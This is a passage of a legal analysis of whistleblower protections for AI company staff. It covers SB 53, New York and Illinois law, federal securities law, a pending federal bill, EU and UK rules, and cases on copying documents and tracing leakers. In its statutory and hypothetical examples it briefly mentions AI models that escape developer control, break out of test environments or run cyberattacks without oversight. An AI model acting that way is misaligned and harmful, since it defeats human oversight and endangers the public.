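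### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, and the lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November.

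News outlets had not reported an answer from OpenAI by early December, though the company may have replied privately. It had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, but the lawmakers complained that the reply left out the warnings two employees had given before the Hugging Face breach.

The lawmakers described the three researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group. The researchers, however, say they were doing their jobs and shared nothing confidential. If they are right, OpenAI may have dismissed people who had made no unauthorised disclosure.

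### Other AI developers and hidden marks

Other AI developers also dismiss people for leaking, but they disclose little about how they identify the leakers. Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. It mentioned an investigation but did not explain the methods.

No AI developer is publicly known to have traced a source by a hidden mark in a document or an AI output, though a company that did so could keep it secret. An employer with a tool like the one OpenAI reportedly has may not need hidden marks, because it can search for the facts in an article even when no copy of the document has leaked.

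## Which laws protect AI employees from punishment for reporting?

Most American employers can dismiss staff at any time, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An employee dismissed after reporting a danger therefore needs a law that covers the employee, the type of danger and the person who received the report. The employee must also prove a link between the report and the dismissal. Even if the claim succeeds, the award may be small compared with the value of the shares an AI researcher gives up by leaving.

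### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, includes whistleblower rules written for AI developers. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The law gives its main protection to "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that causes harm, and death or injury caused by loss of control over a model.

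It is unclear how many people SB 53 protects. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent theft of model weights. A narrow reading might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The law generally excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers.

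Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
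- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Two OpenAI employees, for example, reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. Their warning concerned dangers on the list, which includes models that escape control or carry out cyberattacks. But they would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that one escape could injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, and a break-in at a site for sharing AI models doesn't obviously meet that test.

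They might have done better to report a broken rule. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and LawAI points out that this now includes violations of SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If OpenAI's framework had promised monitoring that the company was not doing, any employee could have reported this without estimating casualties.

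SB 53's main whistleblower section protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate (text published by the legal research service Counsel Stack). LawAI notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The section does not protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

An employee who is mistaken is still protected if they had reasonable cause for their belief. To win a retaliation case, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons.

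A court can act before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. For example, it could order the company to keep an employee on the payroll, which matters when the employee's shares are due to vest in a few weeks. The court must also consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from using their rights.

An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. The state can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000, but LawAI thinks this is too small to deter a large developer. The maximum penalty is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and less than 1 percent of OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee in 2025.

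### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press's *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception to the sharing requirement for any officer or director accused in the report.

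SB 53 partly meets the Right to Warn signatories' demand for an anonymous route to the board. They wanted the anonymity to be verifiable, but the law requires only a "reasonable" process. LawAI warns that a company could run this process through its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. If only covered employees can use the channel, the pool of people who could have sent a report may also be small.

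Under SB 53, an employee who reports in good faith may use the reporting channel, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection against retaliation. Suppose a researcher honestly reports a danger based on a rumour, and the company works out who sent the report and demotes them. The researcher used the channel properly but may have no claim under SB 53.

### Did late amendments hollow out SB 53?

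Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. The San Francisco Public Press article *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that dozens of lines changed between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, had backed an early draft but criticised the final version.

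Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that the companies also worried about their trade secrets. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said it was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that may be legal. The Public Press wrote that laws for aviation, railways and other industries had protected such reports for years.

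The critics are right to object that contractors lost protection. Contractors can see the same test results as employees, and excluding them does little to protect trade secrets, because SB 53 covers only reports to people inside the company and to authorities such as the Attorney General, not disclosures to competitors.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a foreseeable danger or a violation before anyone is hurt. The Public Press goes too far when it argues that employees have protection only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. Most critical safety incidents require actual harm, but SB 53 uses that term to define which employees are covered, not to limit what they may report. Employees need only reasonable cause for their belief, not the "crystal ball" that Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy described. But the law requires them to judge whether a novel danger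 could injure more than 50 people, and LawAI expects that to discourage reports.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer contains any whistleblower protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed those protections.

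AI company staff in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which is broader than SB 53 in several ways. The law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate, 2022), covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers need only reasonably believe that their employer is breaking a law or creating "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of casualties, and workers may report to any public body, including a member of Congress.

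The main drawback is that an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Telling a supervisor first makes it harder to stay anonymous if the story later appears in the press. The employee may skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if the employer would probably destroy evidence, or if the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception could help employees like the two at OpenAI whose executives reportedly refused to slow down testing.

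Employees have two years to sue. They can win their job back, lost pay and benefits, legal costs, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully. But unlike SB 53, the law does not put a heavy burden of proof on the employer. A court may also order an employee who brings a baseless case to pay the employer's legal fees.

### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, protects whistleblowers. It copies much of California's SB 53, including the definition of covered employees and the 50-casualty threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's anonymous internal reporting channel as an advance on California, but California already requires the same kind of channel.

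The section Illinois copied from SB 53 is hard for an employee to enforce. The Illinois Act creates no right for individuals to sue and sets no penalty for retaliation. It also leaves out the parts of SB 53 that shift the burden of proof to the employer and allow early court orders.

A change to the state's general Whistleblower Act does more for employees, who can sue under that law. The Act already covered any employee who in good faith reported a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds a ban on retaliation against anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of the new AI law.

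The added sentence does not specify who must receive the disclosure, but the Act's main rules list government bodies, managers and board members. A court might therefore protect an employee who went to a journalist, or it might protect only disclosures to the listed recipients. The first employee to rely on the broader reading would take a considerable risk.

SB 315 also exempts covered employees' reports from freedom of information requests, which could otherwise help an employer find out who had complained. But the exemption refers to reports made under Section 30, which doesn't deal with reporting, rather than Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. This looks like a drafting mistake.

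### Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and stock-market listings

Two federal laws written in response to financial scandals already protect some employees at AI companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the act may therefore help employees of listed companies with AI products.

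More AI developers are now subject to it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, was already listed. OpenAI was still preparing to list in August, as the headline of Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) indicates.

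A stock market listing helps a safety whistleblower mainly because the company has to make regular statements to investors. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and a researcher knows the company skipped the test. The researcher can report that the company may have misled investors. But if the company has admitted that its models might cause a disaster, an employee who reports that same danger is not reporting fraud.

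The burden of proof under Sarbanes-Oxley is like SB 53's. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that employees do not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Employees must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, usually within 180 days of the punishment. Those who win can get reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses.

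The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley but covers fewer reports. It provides double back pay, and a reward of 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when a tip leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

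Whether a company is listed on a stock exchange matters less under Dodd-Frank, because an unlisted company can also mislead people who buy its shares. OpenAI staff could therefore use the Act before the company lists, but they would still need to point to a breach of securities law.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect AI employees nationwide who report dangers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it as S.1792 in May 2025, and it has a companion bill in the House, H.R.3460. One sponsor's office argued that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators and the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

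The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report AI-related violations of federal law, or security failures that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. They could also report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this last category the bill's most important feature, because employees would not have to identify a broken law.

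Similar words appear in the law that protects federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. If courts read the AI bill the same way, a general fear that advanced AI will escape human control would probably not qualify. A warning that a particular model had broken out of two test environments, and that the company planned to release it next week, would be much stronger. The two OpenAI employees' warning about monitoring would fall between these examples, and they would not need to predict 50 casualties.

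The bill would protect employees who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It would not cover disclosures to journalists. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so an employee who copied documents unlawfully might lose protection.

The bill borrows its burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law, which uses the same two steps as Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department did not decide the case within 180 days. They would generally have up to six years to go to court, but the aviation law allows only 90 days for the first complaint. The bill sets no different deadline, so an employee who waited a year to complain might lose the chance to sue.

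Under the bill, an employee who wins would get the job back, twice the back pay owed, compensation and legal fees. The bill does not define back pay, so how much is owed depends on whether a court counts stock as pay. For a researcher who earns $300,000 in salary and $1.5 million in stock a year and is out of work for a year, double back pay would be $600,000 if only salary counts and $3.6 million if stock counts too.

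Employers could not use contracts to waive these rights, or force employees into private arbitration first. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, backs the bill but points out that it protects only employees and contractors. A colleague who helps the whistleblower, or a spouse who works for the same company, would have no separate claim.

Luskin compares the bill with earlier laws for particular industries, including a 1978 law on nuclear energy. These precedents make the bill less unusual than it may seem. As of May 2026, however, BillTrack50 recorded no action on the Senate bill since the day it was introduced and referred to committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

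### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, Directive 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive already protected people whose reports about AI concerned one of its existing fields, such as product safety or personal data.

The Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and people who help a whistleblower. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the lack of protection for relatives a significant gap in SB 53, because couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

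Under the Directive, a report must concern a breach, so a danger alone is not enough. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who believes that a company is ignoring such a risk may therefore be able to report a breach without showing that a disaster would injure a particular number of people.

Under the Directive, employees can choose to report internally or to a public authority. They may go to the press if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The Directive puts a heavier burden of proof on employers than the American laws do. Once employees show that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action on other grounds. The amount of compensation varies between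 countries because national laws set the details.

These rules are most useful to people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to Brussels, but if the engineer were fired for it, European law would probably not help them get the job back.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including many agency staff, who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or a danger. The danger can be to the health or safety of a single person. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could therefore be protected for reporting a much smaller danger than SB 53 requires.

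Workers may report to their employer, a lawyer or an official body on a government list. They can go to a journalist only under stricter conditions, for instance if they have already told their employer about the problem and going to the press is reasonable. Employers cannot remove these rights by contract.

The burden of proof in Britain depends on the punishment. An employer that demotes a whistleblower has to show why it did so. If it dismisses one, the tribunal asks whether the disclosure was the main reason, which is harder for the employee to meet than the American "contributing factor" test. Employees who have not worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal must prove this themselves. Compensation has no upper limit, and a dismissed employee has seven days to ask the tribunal to keep their pay going until the hearing.

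### The laws compared

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive the report | What the employee must show | What the employee can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Reasonable cause; report contributed to punishment | Damages, legal fees, early court order |
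| California's general law | Any employee | Breaches of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers | Reasonable cause; report contributed to punishment | Damages, early court order; penalty up to $10,000 |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Supervisor, usually first; public bodies | Reasonable belief; report led to punishment | Job, lost pay, penalty up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
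| Illinois Whistleblower Act, with SB 315's changes from January 2027 | Any employee | Breaches of law, including SB 315; substantial and specific dangers | Government agencies, managers, board; unclear for breaches of SB 315 | Good-faith belief; report led to punishment | Remedies include job and back pay |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies | Fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reasonable belief; report contributed to punishment | Job, back pay, other losses |
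| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | Breaches of securities law | SEC | Reasonable belief; report led to punishment | Job, double back pay; possible reward |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Breaches of federal law; security failures; substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reasonable belief; report contributed to punishment | Job, double back pay, compensation |
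| EU Directive | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders, helpers, some relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Internal channel, authorities; sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds; a report, then harm | Compensation under national law |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (Britain) | Workers, including many agency staff | Wrongdoing; danger to anyone's health or safety | Employer, lawyer, listed bodies; sometimes the press | Reasonable belief; proof of the reason in some dismissals | Uncapped compensation; pay until the hearing |

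### The OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for giving a warning. They usually give another reason, and the court has to decide how much each reason mattered.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had criticised the company's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. She called the allegation "absolutely false". In a statement quoted by Landymore, OpenAI denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised at the company.

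The sequence of events doesn't strongly support either account. An executive who criticises a product can also mistreat a colleague, and a company can use a colleague's complaint as a pretext for dismissal. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after the executive opposed the product, who decided to dismiss the executive, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. OpenAI would hold most of the records that show this.

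Even if she proved that her criticism contributed to her dismissal, she might not have been protected. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would probably have needed to report a violation of law to be protected. Under the proposed federal Act, she could have argued that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to public health, but a court might have disagreed.

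### The xAI engineer's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and SpaceX in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's account of the case, describes him as one of xAI's earliest employees. He joined the team that refined Grok after its initial training. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that his warnings included the risk that Grok could spread discrimination or information tied to weapons.

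Kim says he complained repeatedly to his supervisors and that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned safety presentation to its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). xAI can contest these allegations by offering evidence of another reason for the dismissal.

Documenting the timing would help Kim show that his supervisors knew about his concerns and that his warnings were about to reach more senior people. It would help much less if xAI had decided to dismiss him before anyone scheduled the presentation. E-mails, calendar entries and performance reviews could show which came first.

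Kim cannot benefit from the newer protections because SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal and SpaceX did not list its shares until the following June. If he relies on California's general whistleblower law, he must show that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI was breaking a law. His concern about discrimination may fit that law better than his concern about weapons information, unless he can identify a rule that xAI broke.

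### How much the burden of proof matters

Timing is weaker evidence of retaliation when many employees speak up. As the previous section described, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing AI development. If a company normally dismissed 2 percent of its staff every three months, about eight of the signatories would lose their jobs in that time even if nobody held the petition against them. Dismissing an employee with years of good reviews two days after they privately warned a manager would be much more suspicious.

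An employer often has more than one motive. Suppose a judge thinks it 70 percent likely that an employee's warning contributed to their dismissal, but 60 percent likely that the company would have dismissed them anyway for poor work. If the employee had to prove that they would have kept their job without the warning, they would lose. Under SB 53 or Sarbanes-Oxley, they would probably win, because 70 percent is enough to establish that the warning was a contributing factor, while 60 percent falls short of the clear and convincing evidence the company needs to show that it would have dismissed them anyway.

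The rule does not help an employee who cannot complete the first step. If the employee reported anonymously, the best evidence that the employer had identified them may be in the company's own investigation files.

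## May an insider copy company documents, and may the company trace the source?

An employee may have the right to tell a regulator about a skipped safety test and still be sued for copying the test records. The company may also want to use those records to identify who sent them. US courts have ruled on copying many times, but the closest US ruling on tracing concerns a company that revealed a whistleblower's name rather than one that tried to discover it.

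### Confidentiality agreements

Companies usually require new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, which can be very broad. Charles Erhart signed one in 2013, when he became an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego. According to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc* (2017), he promised not to disclose the bank's confidential information "in any manner whatsoever" unless his work required it or the bank agreed in writing. Read literally, this would have stopped him from showing a confidential document to the police. The promise still applied after he left the bank, and he had to return every confidential file when he left.

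Courts can refuse to enforce a confidentiality promise when enforcing it would be against public policy, and some statutes and regulations limit such promises directly. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", as quoted by Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents whistleblowers. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements alleged restrictions of this kind. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC. California's SB 53 separately bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports about catastrophic risks.

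### The trade-secret immunity

A company can also sue under trade secret law, and prosecutors can bring charges. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model designs and unpublished test results may qualify.

Since 2016, a federal provision, section 1833(b) in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, has given people immunity from both federal and state trade secret law if their disclosure meets three conditions:

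- they make it in confidence;
- it goes, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer;
- its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The rest of the provision, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, extends the immunity to contractors and consultants. It also lets an employee who sues over retaliation use the trade secret in court, as long as documents containing it stay under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't tell an employee about it cannot recover legal fees or punitive damages from that employee under the federal trade secret statute.

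The immunity applies only to trade secret claims, so a company can still sue for breach of contract or under a computer-misuse law. It also does not excuse unlawful access, so an engineer who opens a file as part of the job is in a much better position than one who borrows a colleague's password. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, foreign regulators or private evaluators such as METR.

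Few courts have ruled on the immunity. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 ruling for a dismissed manager who had kept company secrets and disclosed some to her lawyer. She made that disclosure under a court order, so the case is a poor guide for an employee who acts without one.

### When the danger breaks no law

Suppose a researcher finds that a new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The company has followed its published safety framework and still plans to release the model. If the researcher is a covered employee, SB 53 protects a report about this catastrophic risk to California's Attorney General, and the company cannot use its confidentiality agreement to prevent the report.

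The federal immunity may not apply, however, because the researcher doesn't suspect a violation. The company could claim that the report disclosed a trade secret. A court might well reject that claim, since accepting it would defeat the purpose of SB 53, but the researcher would have to defeat the claim without the immunity. The immunity also requires a suspected violation when the researcher talks to a lawyer, although asking a lawyer whether the company has broken the law could count as investigating one.

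### Erhart v. BofI

Erhart's case shows that a lot can depend on what an employee does with the copies. In March 2015 his supervisor resigned abruptly, and Erhart feared that the bank would destroy records of wrongdoing. He had taken home about 500 pages. He e-mailed files to himself, copied others to a USB drive, and sent his mother a spreadsheet with customers' social security numbers for safekeeping. He also opened some files on his girlfriend's computer because it had software he lacked. He gave documents to the bank's main regulator, which had asked him to bring what he had.

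That October he sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times reported the lawsuit the next day, the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30 percent, and the bank countersued within days.

Judge Cynthia Bashant ruled in 2017 that the bank could not hold Erhart liable for giving the government documents about suspected wrongdoing. But she also ruled that "leaks to the media are not protected" under the laws he relied on, according to Money Laundering News' *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017). Erhart denied leaking anything to the press.

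She left the question of the copying to a jury. The law firm Outten & Golden (2017) explains that jurors could find Erhart's e-mail to his mother and his use of his girlfriend's computer "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. According to Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures*, it helped that Erhart said he had matched each document to a specific allegation. Other decisions have been harsher on employees. JD Supra cites a 2011 case, *Cafasso*, in which a federal appeals court upheld an employer's claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and a 2012 decision by a Labor Department board against an employee who had secretly recorded conversations and downloaded company data.

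In 2022 the jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million and rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, according to a press release, *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). The Ninth Circuit's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025) upheld the award almost ten years after he went to the regulator. The bank had argued that it would have dismissed anyone who failed to return from medical leave, but it offered no evidence that it had ever done so. In July 2025 it asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the decision, according to Konnath's *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win* (2025).

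The bank also sued Erhart's mother and former girlfriend, and its chief executive separately sued Erhart for taking his personal financial records. A jury awarded the chief executive $1,502, and the trial judge then ordered Erhart to pay about $1.3 million of the chief executive's legal fees. In *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023), the California Court of Appeal reversed both awards because the judge had misdirected the jury. Under one instruction, Erhart had to have believed that the documents would otherwise be lost or destroyed, but the court found no apparent basis for this condition in California law. An employee with a good defence may still have to pay for years of litigation before a court accepts it.

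### Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright

New Jersey's Supreme Court treated taking a document and using it as separate acts in the case of Joyce Quinlan, who worked in human resources at the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright. Quinlan believed the company had denied her a promotion because she was a woman. Littler (2010) reports that she secretly copied more than 1,800 pages and gave them to her lawyer, although she had signed a confidentiality agreement.

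The court set out seven factors for such cases, including how the employee got the document, whom they showed it to, how sensitive it was, and why they copied it instead of describing it. It decided that Quinlan's copying was not protected, but that her lawyers' use of one document, her boss's performance appraisal, was (Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*). The company could therefore have dismissed her for taking the papers but not for using the appraisal in her case. Justice Albin, who dissented, called this a "hair-splitting distinction" (Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets*) and feared it would reward theft. The distinction also creates a problem for employees, because an employer that objects to the use of a document can say it objected to the copying.

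An employee who wins a civil case can still face criminal charges. In 2015 the same court let prosecutors continue a case against Saavedra, a public employee whose lawyer had handed over copied documents during her discrimination lawsuit. HRMA-NJ's *New Jersey Supreme Court's Saavedra Decision Serves as Warning to Employees* (2015) notes that the charges included theft, which can also apply to private employees.

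### Copying under the EU directive

Under Article 21 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person who makes a protected report is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself.

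According to the directive's preamble, the protection is meant to cover an employee who copies documents or takes them off the premises in breach of contract, and even one who reads a colleague's e-mails or files they don't normally use for work. Hacking and trespass remain matters for national criminal law. But Article 21, like the rest of the directive, doesn't protect someone who reveals a danger that breaks no rule.

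### The EU duty of confidentiality

Article 16 of the directive also prohibits revealing the reporter's identity without their explicit consent, except to the authorised staff who receive or follow up reports. The same rule covers any other information from which someone could deduce the identity, directly or indirectly. The main exception is for official investigations and court proceedings where the law requires disclosure, and the authority must normally warn the reporter first.

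Article 23 requires each country to penalise breaches of this duty, as well as retaliation and attempts to hinder reporting. France punishes a breach with up to two years in prison and a fine of €30,000, while Germany fines deliberate or reckless breaches up to €50,000.

A fingerprinted document is information of this kind. If the compliance team receives an anonymous report and gives the attached memo to a security team that can match it to one employee, the compliance team has probably broken the duty. Article 16 deals mainly with people who handle reports, so it is less clear whether it applies to a security team that got the same memo from a newspaper.

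### Halliburton

In the United States, the closest ruling is the Fifth Circuit's *Halliburton, Incorporated v. LABR* (2014). Anthony Menendez, an accounting director at the energy services company Halliburton, complained confidentially to the SEC in November 2005 about how the company recorded revenue. Three months later he sent the same complaint to the board under his own name. The company's policy promised confidentiality, except for disclosures in the company's interests.

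Four days after that e-mail, the SEC told Halliburton to keep certain documents. The SEC did not identify its source, but Halliburton's general counsel guessed that it was Menendez. He wrote to Menendez's boss and others that the SEC had "opened an inquiry into the allegations of Mr. Menendez", and the boss forwarded the message to 15 people in Menendez's group. Colleagues began to avoid Menendez, who took leave and eventually resigned.

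The court ruled that revealing Menendez's name was illegal retaliation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The test was whether the company's action might well have discouraged a reasonable employee from reporting. Menendez did not have to prove that Halliburton meant to harm him, and he kept his protection even though the SEC recommended no action against the company. He received $30,000.

The judges ruled as they did partly because Menendez's job depended on working with colleagues and his boss had identified him to the people he had accused. The full court voted only 8–7 against rehearing the case, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fifth Circuit Rejects En Banc Rehearing of Halliburton Decision* (2015), and three judges argued that disclosing a whistleblower's name could not be retaliation by itself. Nobody in the case had searched a log or examined a document for marks, so the court did not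 decide whether Halliburton could have looked for the source in secret.

### Barclays

British regulators did punish a search for the author of an anonymous letter. In June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter criticising the bank's hiring of a senior employee and the role of its chief executive, Jes Staley, in that hiring. The writer claimed to be a shareholder. A second letter, apparently from employees, arrived days later.

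According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, Staley asked the bank's security team to identify the first writer. Colleagues advised him against it and the search stopped. In July he misunderstood an update from the compliance department, assumed that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and restarted the search without checking. Contacts in the United States found out when and where somebody had bought the postage, and what it cost. The security team then tried and failed to get video of the purchase, and never identified the writer.

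The PRA fined Staley £321,230. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main financial regulator, fined him £321,200 (FCA's *Final Notice* (2018)). Although his search failed, it counted against him because he had a personal interest in the complaint and had bypassed the people responsible for investigating it. The PRA warned that identifying the whistleblower could have deterred future ones. Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018) reports that New York's financial regulator later fined Barclays $15 million.

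These fines do not establish that every search is illegal. Staley was fined for failing to act with "due skill, care and diligence", a duty that financial regulators impose on people who work in banks. Barclays' own policy allowed its whistleblowing team to identify an anonymous reporter whose allegations were both false and malicious. After the case, Barclays had to tell the regulators each year, until the end of 2020, about any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower (Bank of England). AI developers have no equivalent regulator, so a chief executive who ordered the same search at one would not be subject to the duty Staley breached.

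### Logs, fingerprints and phones

No general US law stops a company from reading its own access logs, and companies often have good reason to read them. The law is less clear when a company searches for someone it knows has reported to a regulator. Under the test in Halliburton, an employee could argue that an announced search would discourage others from reporting. The argument is weaker for a secret search, which can't discourage people who never hear of it. If the search concerned a report to the SEC, the employee could also argue that it impeded communication with the agency, in breach of Rule 21F-17. No US court appears to have decided either point.

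Hidden fingerprints are harder to challenge because the company adds them to everyone's copy before anyone has reported anything. The legal risk begins when the company uses one to identify someone who made a protected report. A record that the company traced a regulator's copy to an employee would also help that employee prove that the company knew about the report.

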